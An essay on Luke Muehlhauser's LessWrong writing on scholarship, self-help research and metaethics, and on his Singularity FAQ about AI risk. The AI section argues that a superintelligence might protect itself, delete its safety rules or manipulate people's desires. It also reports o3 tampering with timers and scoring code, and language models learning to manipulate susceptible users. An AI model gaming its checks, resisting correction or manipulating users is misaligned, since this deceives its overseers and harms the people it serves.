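# Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong writing and his path to leading the Singularity Institute

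## Who was Luke Muehlhauser when he came to LessWrong, and how did he write?

Luke Muehlhauser is an American writer and researcher who posted on the forum LessWrong under the name "lukeprog". In 2011 and 2012 he wrote many posts there, on subjects including procrastination, the meaning of moral words, and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them cited a lot of academic work. During 2011 he also rose from unpaid visiting fellow to executive director of the Singularity Institute, the small AI charity that backed the forum.

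### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute in early 2011

LessWrong is a group blog and forum about reasoning. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias essays as its first content. He had arranged the essays in "sequences", series of posts to be read in order, and regulars call these essays "the Sequences". Readers vote on each other's posts and comments, and the points a writer earns from these votes are called karma.

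Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, which he had founded in 2000. Its aim was "Friendly AI", a smarter-than-human AI whose goals make it benefit humanity. In 2011 it operated from four apartments in downtown Berkeley, California. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed several of its people in February 2011, and his published notes give the best picture of it at that time. Yudkowsky, who was paid about $80,000 a year, was turning the Sequences into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic venues. Two others were preparing work for a conference on general AI, and Jasen Murray ran the fellows program, which brought interesting people to Berkeley for a few months, mostly in return for room and board. The institute cost around $500,000 a year to run.

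Michael Vassar, whom the Institute paid about $60,000, wanted a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognized experts who would make sense of the academic literature on practical but confusing topics such as diet. Murray added that he expected the group to run experiments too. The panel would be useful in itself, and it would also show that making sense of the world is a skill. Muehlhauser had started doing something close to this on LessWrong a month earlier, alone and for free.

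In a September 2011 interview with the Institute, which MIRI still hosts, Muehlhauser explained why an AI charity supported a forum about rationality. He said Yudkowsky had written hundreds of essays to build a community of people who could think clearly about hard problems like Friendly AI, and that this community then supplied the Institute with staff and money. Karnofsky's notes fit this account, since the staff listed "evangelism" among their main activities and told him that the fellows program had almost paid for itself in donations. But the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that came in over the previous year, and any donations from the forum's readers were part of the rest.

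The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It has since put the new name into old pages on its website, so those pages don't reliably show what it was called when they were written. The 2011 interview is now titled "Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser", and its questions attribute a 2010 paper to "the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Only one exchange, about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, still has the old abbreviation, SIAI.

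### The atheist blogger

Muehlhauser grew up in Minnesota as the son of an evangelical pastor. He studied psychology at university but decided he learned faster on his own, and he never took a degree. In *Luke Muehlhauser*, the interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2012) raised his lack of a degree with him as a standing criticism.

He tied his interest in rationality to the loss of his faith. As a believer he had set out to learn who the historical Jesus was, and the scholarship, including books by Christian scholars, undermined what he had learned in church. By January 2007, at 21, he no longer believed in God. He told the Institute's interviewer that it disturbed him afterwards how confident he had been in something so wrong. He stopped trusting his intuitions and began to study how human brains make mistakes, such as through confirmation bias (the habit of noticing evidence that supports what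 one already believes). He also changed how he did research. In 2012 he recalled that he used to find a source that shared his assumptions and told him roughly what he wanted to hear, but had since learned to look up the scientific consensus, then the main rival views and the usual criticisms.

In late 2008 Muehlhauser launched a blog, Common Sense Atheism, while working in Los Angeles setting up computer networks for businesses. He filled it with long book reviews and bibliographies of academic articles, and he also ran a philosophy podcast. *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010), a review on The Secular Frontier, noted that he sometimes forgot to turn off the intro music, but judged his discussions deeper than those on most podcasts and his guest list impressive. His guests included the established philosophers Graham Oppy and Erik Wielenberg.

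Then he discovered Yudkowsky's essays and wrote about them publicly as he read. By the time he wrote that theism "drastically fails Solomonoff induction", he was writing for LessWrong's readers, knowingly or not, and some of his audience couldn't follow. In Patheos' *On Getting Out of the Religion Game*, a fellow religion blogger had no idea what the phrase meant and saw little sign that Muehlhauser's other readers did. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that favors hypotheses a short computer program can express.

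### "Catch up before you speak up"

He published his first LessWrong post, *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*, on January 5, 2011. Yudkowsky had named scholarship as one of twelve virtues of rationality, and Muehlhauser complained that even LessWrong practiced it too little. He took his opening examples from public debates about God, a world he knew.

In one of them the agnostic scholar Bart Ehrman paraphrased David Hume's argument that nobody can demonstrate a past miracle. His opponent, the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, put Bayes' theorem on a slide. For a miracle *M* and evidence *E*, the theorem can take this form:

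$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\neg M\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \neg M)}$$

Ehrman had discussed only the first factor on the right, how improbable a miracle is before anyone looks at the evidence. Craig pointed out that the second factor also matters, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the miracle had happened than if it had not. Ehrman had no answer. Muehlhauser, who thought Craig was wrong, wrote that the correct reply was on pages 298 to 341 of J. H. Sobel's *Logic and Theism*, and that two decades of scholarly work on Hume's argument had involved Bayes' theorem. In his other example, Christopher Hitchens asked Craig who had designed the Designer and warned of an infinite regress. Craig won the point by pointing out that every successful scientific explanation faces the same regress, since one can always ask "why?" again.

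These stories show that people lose debates when they don't know the relevant literature. His critics soon raised the separate question of whether reading the literature leads to the truth.

Muehlhauser advised readers to look for existing work to build on before tackling any serious question outside their expertise. He thought three sources were usually enough: the Wikipedia article and its references, then an article in a specialist encyclopedia, then an entry-level textbook. His sharpest example was a recent post on procrastination by Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, which relied on introspection alone. Muehlhauser called this approach inefficient. He also observed that formal epistemology, a branch of philosophy, works on LessWrong's favorite topics (the mathematics of belief, choice and induction), and that most of the forum's readers seemed never to have heard of it. The next day he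 posted a reading list, *An Overview of Formal Epistemology (links)*.

In the same post, he admitted that he had said "almost nothing that is original" in more than 1,000 posts on his own blog. He summarized experts so that he and his readers could catch up on the current state of a debate before trying to add to it.

Summaries of this kind depend on the choice of sources, and in *The Best Textbooks on Every Subject*, from early 2011, he asked the forum to help choose them. Anyone recommending a textbook had to have read at least two others on the same subject, name them, and explain why the recommended one was better. He wanted to screen out books that impress people who have read nothing else. A popular LessWrong author had recommended Bertrand Russell's *A History of Western Philosophy* to him. When Muehlhauser objected that it was more polemical and less accurate than the other big histories,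 the author admitted that he hadn't read much else in the field.

By 2017 the list held nearly fifty recommendations, six of them Muehlhauser's own. The rule does little more than guard against narrow reading. A user called joshkaufman followed it while recommending *The Personal MBA* by Kaufman, apparently his own book. Readers also disagreed about electrodynamics, where one put Griffiths first and another ranked Purcell above Griffiths. Still, the list gives newcomers a set of informed comparisons, which is a good deal more than most reading lists offer.

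### The research procedure

Muehlhauser laid out his full routine in *Scholarship*, a how-to guide of May 9, 2011. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Find out what specialists call the subject. He spent months hunting for "scientific self-help" before he learned that professionals call it the psychology of adjustment. With the right term he quickly found two textbooks.
2. Look for a review article from the past five years, which will explain the vocabulary, sort the solved problems from the open ones and point to the key studies. A recent edited volume of such reviews is better still, because a book by one author gives only that author's perspective. For basic questions an entry-level textbook may be just as good.
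3. Follow the references down to individual researchers. Check the recent publications on their home pages, read the abstracts, and list the few papers that deserve a close reading.
4. Get the papers, from the open web, a computer in a university library, or the author by email. When he could not get one, he decided how far to trust its conclusions from the abstract, the researcher's record and other people's responses.
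5. Skim for flaws in the experimental design or the argument, and keep an eye on the clock, since reading 100 papers costs far more than reading 100 abstracts.
6. Email a researcher with a narrow question that quotes the paper. Philosophers, he found, get more excited about such letters than neuroscientists, whom journalists already call.
7. Write up the results for everyone else.

His search for the neuroscience of desire is an example of this. He warned that a newcomer would find little on Wikipedia and basically nothing under "desire" in the index of a large neuroscience textbook. It took him a while to discover that the study of emotion in the brain is called affective neuroscience, and reading that research taught him a lot about pleasure but not much about desire. Through this search, he worked out that he wanted to understand desire as the thing that drives action under uncertainty,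 not as an emotion. That question belongs to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value and make choices. In 2007 neuroeconomics had three review articles and no decent edited volume. *Decision Making and the Brain* came out a year later and became one of his main sources.

In the guide's opening, Muehlhauser described himself as someone who "now consumes whole fields of knowledge in mere weeks". A reader who had been teaching himself technical subjects for more than ten years strongly disagreed. Mathematics had taken him nearly two years of rigorous study, and antenna design alone had taken over six months. As a test, he suggested downloading a university's postgraduate exam and seeing whether you can answer half of it. Muehlhauser backed down at once. He replied that he had never meant mastery, which in most fields was not worth his time, and that he had understood the fields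 well enough to get the information he wanted from them. His posts should be judged by that standard. His claim about weeks was accurate enough for a small field, since he estimated that finding and reading or skimming 90 percent of the literature on machine ethics took him about 40 hours.

### What readers objected to

When Muehlhauser complained again that LessWrong rarely cited academic work on its own central topics, one reader replied that he was conflating studying a literature with citing it. The reader argued that citing a literature after concluding that everybody in it is on the wrong track mostly serves to show the audience that one has done the reading. The reader saw little reason to do this if the audience would take the writer seriously anyway. Rebutting the wrong approaches also takes effort, the reader added, and is worthwhile only if the people corrected are likely to contribute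 something afterwards.

Muehlhauser granted that this was probably right to some degree, but said he had already learned many things from the machine ethics literature after reading only a quarter of it. When someone wanted an example, he asked for patience because he was writing several articles and a book. His answer gives a reason to read a literature but doesn't address the point about citing it. Another commenter gave a better answer, which was that citations let readers check an argument without having to find the relevant work themselves.

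The worry about display came up again in other forms. A reader called Perplexed objected to a sentence in which Muehlhauser attributed a mistaken view of pleasure to Jeremy Bentham. Perplexed wrote that the name added nothing to the argument and had left him wondering what Bentham really meant by "pleasure". Muehlhauser added "shiny distraction" to his published list of the costs of scholarship and thanked Perplexed by name. But in early 2012 a reader was still complaining that Muehlhauser linked to earlier posts "every other word".

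The more serious objection came from the user Vladimir_M. In *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, he agreed that academic work is usually the best place to start, but argued that in some fields the mainstream has drifted away from reality, and outsiders need a way to tell which. He looked at whether a field still had tractable problems and whether people had ideological reasons to favor particular answers. Replying to Muehlhauser in March 2011, he added that every claimed benefit of scholarship depends on the field being sound. The leading scholars in an unsound field are still intelligent people who argue well, so a newcomer who reads them carefully may be talked into their errors.

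Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He had already written that some subjects make people dumber (his candidates included postmodernism and most analytic philosophy) and that heuristics exist for judging a field's value. In the May guide he warned that a good edited volume does not protect readers when the whole field is "mostly misguided". But he offered no test of his own there for recognizing such a field, and his procedure begins with a field's own reviews and textbooks, so it takes in any mistakes those sources share.

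His first example had shown the problem. He had countered Yudkowsky's post on procrastination with a link to a chapter of the book *Psychological Self-Help*. A commenter read the chapter and found casual surveys and vague categories, such as "relaxed" and "tense-afraid" procrastinators. Muehlhauser asked whether Yudkowsky's introspection was really more useful than the controlled experiments in the book, but the commenter could not find any. Muehlhauser answered "Oops" and said that the chapter had none, though other parts of the book mentioned a few. Another commenter thought the chapter mostly irrelevant because it dealt with chores that people dislike, while Yudkowsky was trying to explain why he put off work that he enjoyed.

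Muehlhauser kept looking and found "The Nature of Procrastination" on Google Scholar. This 2007 paper by the psychologist Piers Steel is half review and half meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). He used it to find the sources for *How to Beat Procrastination*, which he posted on February 5, 2011, one month after telling Yudkowsky to do the reading.

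## What did his posts on self-help and metaethics argue, and how well have they held up?

The procrastination post belonged to "The Science of Winning at Life", a sequence in which Muehlhauser summarized research on everyday problems. LessWrong Wiki's *The Science of Winning at Life* lists seven posts, on subjects including procrastination, happiness, romantic relationships and the effect of situations on behavior. Each post ends with footnotes and a long list of academic references. Some people had suggested that LessWrong's readers would get better at reaching their goals if they first caught up with the scientific literature on self-help and then practiced what it recommends. Muehlhauser agreed and set out to review the literature for them.

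### The procrastination equation

Most of the advice in *How to Beat Procrastination* came from a popular book by Piers Steel, and so did its three characters. Eddie, a salesman, expects another rejection and puts off his cold calls. Valerie has to write a dull essay on municipal politics. Tom means to book a hotel room for his vacation but keeps getting distracted until the rooms near the beach are gone. Muehlhauser cited 39 studies linking procrastination to Eddie's problem, low confidence, and over a dozen linking it to Valerie's, dislike of the task. (In a footnote he used these last studies against Yudkowsky, who had written that the pain of working is probably not why people procrastinate.) But the strongest predictor was Tom's problem, impulsiveness. With the delay before a reward added, this gives Steel's equation:

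$$\text{Motivation}=\frac{\text{Expectancy}\times\text{Value}}{\text{Impulsiveness}\times\text{Delay}}$$

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks the reward is. Value is the size of the reward, including how pleasant the work itself is. Delay is the time until the reward arrives, and impulsiveness is how strongly a delay weakens this person's motivation for this task. Scientific American's *Why Do Today What You Can Put Off Until Tomorrow* explained the *I* in the formula as the "immediacy" of the task, which is backwards, since a more immediate reward should motivate people more.

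The printed equation is a simplification. As the delay approaches zero, motivation becomes infinite, so the full version has a constant in the denominator. With a constant of 1, it reads:

$$M=\frac{E\times V}{1+I\times D}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a student values her term paper at 100, sees an 80 percent chance of a good grade, and has an impulsiveness of 1 when delay is measured in days. A film tonight is worth only 10 to her, but it is certain and immediate, so her motivation to watch it is 10. Twenty days before the deadline, her motivation to write is 80/21, or about 3.8, so she watches the film. Her motivation to write reaches 10 seven days before the deadline, when it is 80/8. For a student twice as impulsive, it reaches 10 only three and a half days before. If the first student felt certain of a good grade, she would start nine days before the deadline.

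The constant matters because without it, doubling someone's impulsiveness halves her motivation for the paper and for every competing activity, so it can't change which one she chooses. A reader pointed this out in the comments. Another, Vladimir Nesov, called the equation pseudomath and would have preferred a plain statement that two factors raise motivation and two lower it. Muehlhauser replied that he was deliberately using the equation rhetorically, and that the papers he had uploaded for readers contained the real one.

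To raise expectancy, he advised setting a series of challenging but achievable goals and noticing each success. To raise value, he suggested making a boring task harder until it matches your skill, or pairing it with a treat. To handle impulsiveness, he recommended removing temptations in advance by unplugging the router, or staking money that will go to an organization you hate if you fail. He thought people could usually do little about delay. When a reader suggested a mid-semester deadline for a draft, he agreed and said he had left such things out to keep the post short.

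Steel himself praised the summary in the comments, joking that if it were any better, nobody would need to buy the book. He was less sure about rewarding oneself, because people bend their own rules. Muehlhauser had written that he bribed himself with frozen yogurt. Another reader objected that someone who can have it whenever he likes is really depriving himself of it until the work is done, and may come to hate the work more.

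*My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination* describes how Muehlhauser applied the theory to his own work. A critic there argued that because the terms multiply, a procrastinator needs to know which term he can change most easily rather than which one is unusually low, since a term may be low because he has little control over it. The critic is right, and this makes sorting people into Eddies, Valeries and Toms less useful than it looks.

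Steel's theory is still a serious account of procrastination, but it has a strong rival. The psychologists Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl argue that people procrastinate to escape bad feelings about a task. The advice in Muehlhauser's post has had less direct support. Wendelien van Eerde and Katrin Klingsieck (2018) pooled 24 studies of attempts to reduce procrastination and found that cognitive behavioral therapy, which the post doesn't mention, worked better than the other approaches.

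### Happiness, and the power of situations

In *How to Be Happy*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had been unhappy for most of his life, then spent two years studying the science of happiness, and now could not remember the last time he had been unhappy for longer than 20 minutes. He warned that most people should not expect the same. The post ranks about a dozen methods by his own reading of the literature, and a footnote lists others, such as expressive writing, that he left out because the evidence was mixed.

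He claimed that even lottery winners and people who have just become quadriplegic change less in happiness than one would expect. He cited a 1978 paper by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people recently paralyzed in accidents and 22 controls, and asked them to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, barely above the controls' 3.8, but the accident victims were clearly less happy, at 3.0. The sample was tiny, and the researchers interviewed people only after the event, which is a poor way to measure change.

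Later studies had better data. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that questioned the same people year after year, and found that life satisfaction dropped considerably when people became disabled and then recovered little. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes had raised winners' life satisfaction, and the gain had not faded after more than a decade. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller, which is closer to what Muehlhauser wrote. His statement that money matters little above the poverty line has held up less well, since Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) found that happiness keeps rising with income for most people.

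The advice to write down five things one is grateful for has held up better. "It sounds childish, but it works", Muehlhauser wrote, citing a 2003 paper by Robert Emmons and Michael McCullough among others. In its first experiment, about 200 students filled in weekly reports for about ten weeks. One group listed up to five things they were grateful for, another listed hassles, and a third listed events of any kind. The gratitude group rated their lives as a whole more favorably than either other group did. Choi and colleagues (2025) pooled 145 papers on gratitude exercises, with nearly 25,000 participants in 28 countries, and found a small average gain in well-being, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Muehlhauser gave no effect sizes.

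He wrote the next post, on situationist psychology, two days into his visiting fellowship at the Singularity Institute. Situationists hold that circumstances often shape behavior more than character does. Muehlhauser took this as good news, because people can change their circumstances, and he advised readers who wanted to become more rational to live with rationalists. The people he had just met seemed "a level or two above me" in everyday reasoning.

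His opening example was Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In Milgram's first published experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the procedure but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 percent of his participants were ready to continue, against 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found 90 percent obedience in a similarly shortened version in Poland. The obedience finding has therefore held up well. Muehlhauser also cited Philip Zimbardo's prison simulation as proof that ordinary people in such a setting can become cruel, but that evidence is not solid, because Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in its archives that the experimenters had coached the guards.

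Muehlhauser referred readers to a book by the philosopher John Doris for the rest of the literature. One study that Doris made famous among philosophers, by Alice Isen and Paula Levin in 1972, tested whether people leaving a phone booth would help a stranger who had dropped some papers. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime in the coin return helped, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. By 1977 two other teams had tried and failed to reproduce this result. Muehlhauser could have found those failures in 2011, although a reader who follows his procedure and starts from a good review could easily miss them.

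Readers also pointed out that Milgram showed only that an immediate situation affects immediate behavior, while Muehlhauser wanted to conclude that living among rationalists for months changes a person's lasting habits. Another reader added that a single encounter is a very small sample of anyone's behavior, and that stable traits predict behavior quite well once researchers average over many occasions. Muehlhauser admitted that he had run no experiment on the Institute's fellows.

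In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Nearly all of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. This fit Vladimir_M's worry about unsound fields, and psychology was a field Muehlhauser had trusted. Nearly fifteen years after the sequence, a reader who said he loved it asked LessWrong for something newer because he thought some of it had probably been disproven. One recent candidate, from the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, sorts 82 popular techniques by how strongly research supports them. Muehlhauser's posts cite many studies for each technique but seldom grade the evidence that way.

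### Doing without the word "ought"

Muehlhauser was more ambitious in philosophy. He had predicted that "we" could solve metaethics (the study of what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts) within fifteen years. A few months later, in the spring of 2011, he announced that much of it could be solved right away, and that his new sequence would do so. He planned to clear away the standard academic debates, then write up progress that a few people, mostly at the Singularity Institute, had made on Yudkowsky's approach, and finally list the open problems for others to work on. He got as far as four posts in 2011 and one in 2017, according to his index page for the sequence, *No-Nonsense Metaethics* (lukeprog, 2017).

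He began with conceptual analysis, the practice of testing a definition against people's intuitions about how to use the word. In one example, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does, because a microphone would record a sound with nobody around. Barry says it doesn't, and imagines aliens who have no ears but still hear sounds in their heads. They agree that the air vibrates and that nobody has an auditory experience. They disagree only about whether "sound" means the vibration or the experience, and the argument ends as soon as they stop using the word and say which one they mean. LessWrong users call this "tabooing" a word.

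Muehlhauser claimed that much of moral philosophy is a longer version of Albert and Barry's argument. His main example was the philosopher Frank Jackson, who holds that moral words get their meaning from a network of widely accepted beliefs, such as that intentional killing is normally wrong and that courageous people are more likely to do what is right. Muehlhauser replied that people are confused about these words and disagree about which of the beliefs matter, so philosophers who work this way will never finish.

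In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, published about two weeks later, he treated moral words the way he had treated "sound". An imaginary "austere metaethicist" answers every moral question by asking what the speaker means. The writer Sam Harris asks whether a Northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism, and by "better" he means whatever tends to maximize the well-being of conscious creatures. The question is then factual, and the evidence favors the welfare state. William Lane Craig, the debater from Muehlhauser's first LessWrong post, asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". Muehlhauser, an atheist, replies that this definition doesn't connect to reality, just as it wouldn't if someone defined "sound" as a message that fairies carry through the air.

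He took the same approach to whether morality is objective. "Objective" might mean independent of minds, independent of anyone's opinion, or independent of human opinion. Harris's morality is objective in the last two senses, since torture would still reduce well-being even if everyone were brainwashed into approving of it. Craig's is objective only in the last sense, because it depends on God's opinion. A morality based on the preferences of Washoe the chimpanzee would also be objective in that sense, and Muehlhauser suspected that Craig's audiences would be less impressed if they noticed this.

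The hardest case is David Hume's complaint that writers move from statements about what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Muehlhauser responded by asking for that explanation. For example, "If you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn" becomes a prediction that if you eat less than you burn, you are more likely to get what you want. He then argued that every use of "ought" either refers, eventually, to the world of math and physics, in which case there is no gap between "is" and "ought", or refers to nothing.

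A footnote makes this depend on reductionism, roughly the view that everything real comes down to such things. Philosophers who believe in irreducible moral facts reject that premise, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Muehlhauser acknowledged this and said that a debate with them would have to turn to reductionism itself.

Muehlhauser also imagined Alex, who wants to do what is right but doesn't know what "right" means. His austere metaethicist can only tell her that she hasn't asked a coherent question. An "empathic" one would help her work out which processes in her brain produced the question, and so what would answer it. Muehlhauser considered this much harder. He also thought it was necessary for Friendly AI, because people who remake the world according to a bad guess about what they want are unlikely to get what they want. He took up the same problem in the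 paper "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics".

### The question people were really asking

A newcomer to the forum, asr, thought the austere metaethicist was missing the point. He argued that people dispute whether an act is moral, and sometimes change their minds, without changing their definitions or even having clear ones. His examples were the growing opposition to slavery and, later, to official racism. He added that terms such as "well-being" are nearly as contested as the moral words they replace. Muehlhauser answered that his post was already too long to break such terms down. asr replied that he would most like future posts to carry out one difficult reduction far enough to show that the method works.

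A well-known philosophical argument lies behind asr's first point. If Harris and Craig mean different things by "ought", then they aren't contradicting each other when one says we ought to give to charity and the other says we ought not, though they certainly seem to be. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this kind of objection to naturalistic theories of moral language in the early 1990s, using a thought experiment about a "Moral Twin Earth". Muehlhauser could reply that many such disputes really are verbal, but that is hard to believe of disputes about slavery.

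The LessWrong user Will Sawin raised a different objection in "A Defense of Naive Metaethics", posted on June 9, 2011. He argued that some statements about what we should do cannot be reduced, by definition, to statements about the physical world. Someone deciding what to do concludes "I ought to do this", which seems to mean more than any description of the facts or of the person's own opinions. Sawin also thought that the human mind has a module for processing "ought". Muehlhauser found this implausible given thirty years of research in psychology and neuroscience, but the argument about deciding does not depend on the module.

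Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime contributor to the forum, raised the most damaging objection. People ask what the right thing to do is, but they also ask which theory of decision-making is correct and which probabilities are right to start from before seeing evidence. Dai thought all these questions might involve a single idea of correctness, and he wasn't willing to rule this out before anyone understood it. He thought Muehlhauser had the order backwards and should first find out what people mean, then see whether it reduces to math and physics. In his view, philosophers who argue over whether morality is real are arguing about that intended meaning, so pointing out that people can stipulate different definitions answers a question "nobody is particularly interested in".

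Dai concluded that Muehlhauser had not dissolved the question people were really asking. "No, I haven't, and I've tried to be clear about that", Muehlhauser replied. He said he had dissolved some debates he saw some people having. He doubted that humans share a single concept of morality and meant to explain why, but other projects came first.

This concession greatly reduces what the sequence accomplishes. It still offers a useful way to stop two people from talking past each other and a sharp reply to speakers who exploit the word "objective", but it doesn't settle whether there are moral facts of the kind Dai had in mind. Philosophers haven't settled that either, and the fifteen years in Muehlhauser's original forecast have now passed. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62 percent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26 percent toward anti-realism.

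In November 2011, in the comments on *Metaethics*, a post about where the sequence was going, Muehlhauser recalled running out of steam on an earlier project about a moral theory called desirism. He hoped the same wouldn't happen again, but it did, and the promised posts on empathic metaethics never appeared. Six years later he adapted part of a report for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project, into *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics*, which he called the "long-overdue concluding post".

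There he treated his moral judgments, such as whether some kind of creature matters morally, as predictions of what he would value if he knew more facts and had more time to consider the arguments. To make this concrete, he imagined thousands of computer copies of himself that spend ages gathering evidence, having new experiences and debating people with other values. The copies then advise him on what to value, and he is free to reject their advice.

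Muehlhauser treated his present intuitions as noisy evidence about the outcome. He compared them to measurements from a faulty instrument because they reflect both his principles and errors, such as a built-in disgust at spiders that he doesn't endorse on reflection. A theory that fits every intuition exactly would fit the errors too. He also proposed predicting what he would think about particular cases in two months, because he could check those predictions.

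This gives Alex something to do, which the austere metaethicist never did. But Muehlhauser could check only the short-range forecasts, and a judgment he will hold in two months may be a poor guide to what his imaginary copies would tell him. He also presented the method as following from his own metaethical approach, which Dai had questioned, so it doesn't answer Dai. The index page lists 327 comments on *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* and none on the concluding post.

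## What did he write about AI, and where do those ideas stand now?

Muehlhauser pursued metaethics partly for the sake of Friendly AI. In 2011, as a visiting fellow, he made the case for Friendly AI in a FAQ for the Singularity Institute's website, which he announced on LessWrong in *Singularity FAQ*. It is now MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a clearer name because futurists used "Singularity" for several events and Muehlhauser meant only one.

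### The FAQ and its argument

Muehlhauser meant an event that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. In Good's scenario, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI. The machine uses that skill to improve itself, which makes it even better at designing AI, and it soon becomes vastly more intelligent than any human. Muehlhauser used "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the machine doesn't have to be conscious.

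He began with what computers could already do. In 1956 a program proved mathematical theorems, in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and in 2011 Watson won at *Jeopardy!* Hardware, data and theory kept accumulating, so he argued that computers might eventually be able to design AI too. The resulting machine would have great power, because humans got their power from intelligence. Whatever its goals, it would achieve them better by protecting itself, keeping those goals and acquiring resources. People need the same resources to live, so the machine could kill them even if it wasn't hostile.

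Muehlhauser then argued that the obvious remedies would fail. Rules that block harmful actions would be obstacles to the machine's goals, and it could delete them or build a second machine without them. A goal of avoiding harm needs a definition of harm, and if harm means pain, the machine could rewire people to feel none. A list of forbidden actions would never be long enough, and he compared it to a cake recipe that reads "Don't use avocados. Don't use a toaster." A machine told to minimize suffering might kill everyone, and one told to maximize pleasure might keep people in jars with their brains rewired to enjoy it.

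He traced these failures to two properties of a superintelligence. "Superpower" is its ability to reach a goal by methods nobody expected, and "literalness" means that it acts on what its designers specified, even if they hoped for something else.

The idea of literalness has held up only in part. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, so getting human values into a machine looked easier than MIRI had suggested. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR found an example of that gap between understanding and caring. When asked to speed up programs, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes tampered with the timer or copied the answer from the scoring code. METR then asked it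 ten times whether the user had intended this, and its answer was no every time.

### What readers changed

Muehlhauser revised the FAQ while people were still commenting on it. After one reader objected to the claim that an AI designed to minimize suffering "would" kill everyone, he changed the word to "might". Another reader pointed out that his list of forecasts mixed different events, since Ray Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 was very different from what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser reworded the list, though it still includes an Intel executive's forecast that human and artificial intelligence will merge. He also added that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons.

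Muehlhauser refused to drop a story about a neural network that was trained to spot tanks in photographs but learned to recognize the weather instead, because the tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days. A reader objected that this was a textbook mistake which practitioners routinely fix. The story is also probably a legend. The writer Gwern Branwen traced its many versions and found no good evidence that it happened. In a version Muehlhauser quoted in 2012, the tanks appear on the sunny day.

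But the risk it illustrates is real. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end.

The best exchange began with another claim in the FAQ, that if harm means thwarting human desires, the machine "could rewire human desires". A reader replied that people want to keep their desires, so rewiring them would break the rule against harm. Muehlhauser answered that this wish could not stop a superintelligence with a complete neuroscience. His answer missed the point, because the reader was asking what the machine would try to do, not whether people could prevent it.

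A third person identified three possible meanings of "human desires". Let $S(w,D)$ be how well a future world $w$ satisfies a set of desires $D$.

- **The desires of whoever lives in that future.** The machine maximizes $S(w,D_w)$. It can score highly by changing people until they want something easy. Their present objection doesn't count, because they will no longer have it.
- **The desires people have when the machine starts.** The machine maximizes $S(w,D_0)$. It gains nothing by rewiring anyone, but it holds humanity to its present wishes forever.
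- **The desires people have at each moment.** The machine maximizes $S(w,D_t)$ and keeps updating $D_t$. Suppose people want quiet cities now and will later want lively ones. By today's desires, a quiet world scores 10 and a lively one 4. If the machine goes on updating, it will end up building the lively world. If it deletes the part of itself that updates, it will build the quiet one. It makes this choice by today's desires, so it deletes the updater and turns into the second machine.

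The objector replied that he also wanted to be able to change his mind, and that the second machine would have to respect this. The answer was that the machine would then have a reason to steer him toward desires that were easy to satisfy, by any method he hadn't ruled out. It might talk to him very persuasively or arrange which philosophers he met.

The objector was right that Muehlhauser's sentence is true only on the first reading, though it is still in the FAQ. The commenter's version is the better argument, and researchers have since taken up the same problem. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when an AI can influence what people want. Each one either rewarded unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. In a related 2025 paper, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some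 models learned to manipulate easily swayed users, even when they made up only 2 percent of the total, and behaved normally with the rest.

### The same case for other audiences

Muehlhauser made the case again in *Facing the Singularity*, an online book for laypeople that he later renamed *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Some readers preferred its chatty style to his formal one. Others worried about his preface about losing his faith, because critics already compared belief in the Singularity to a religion.

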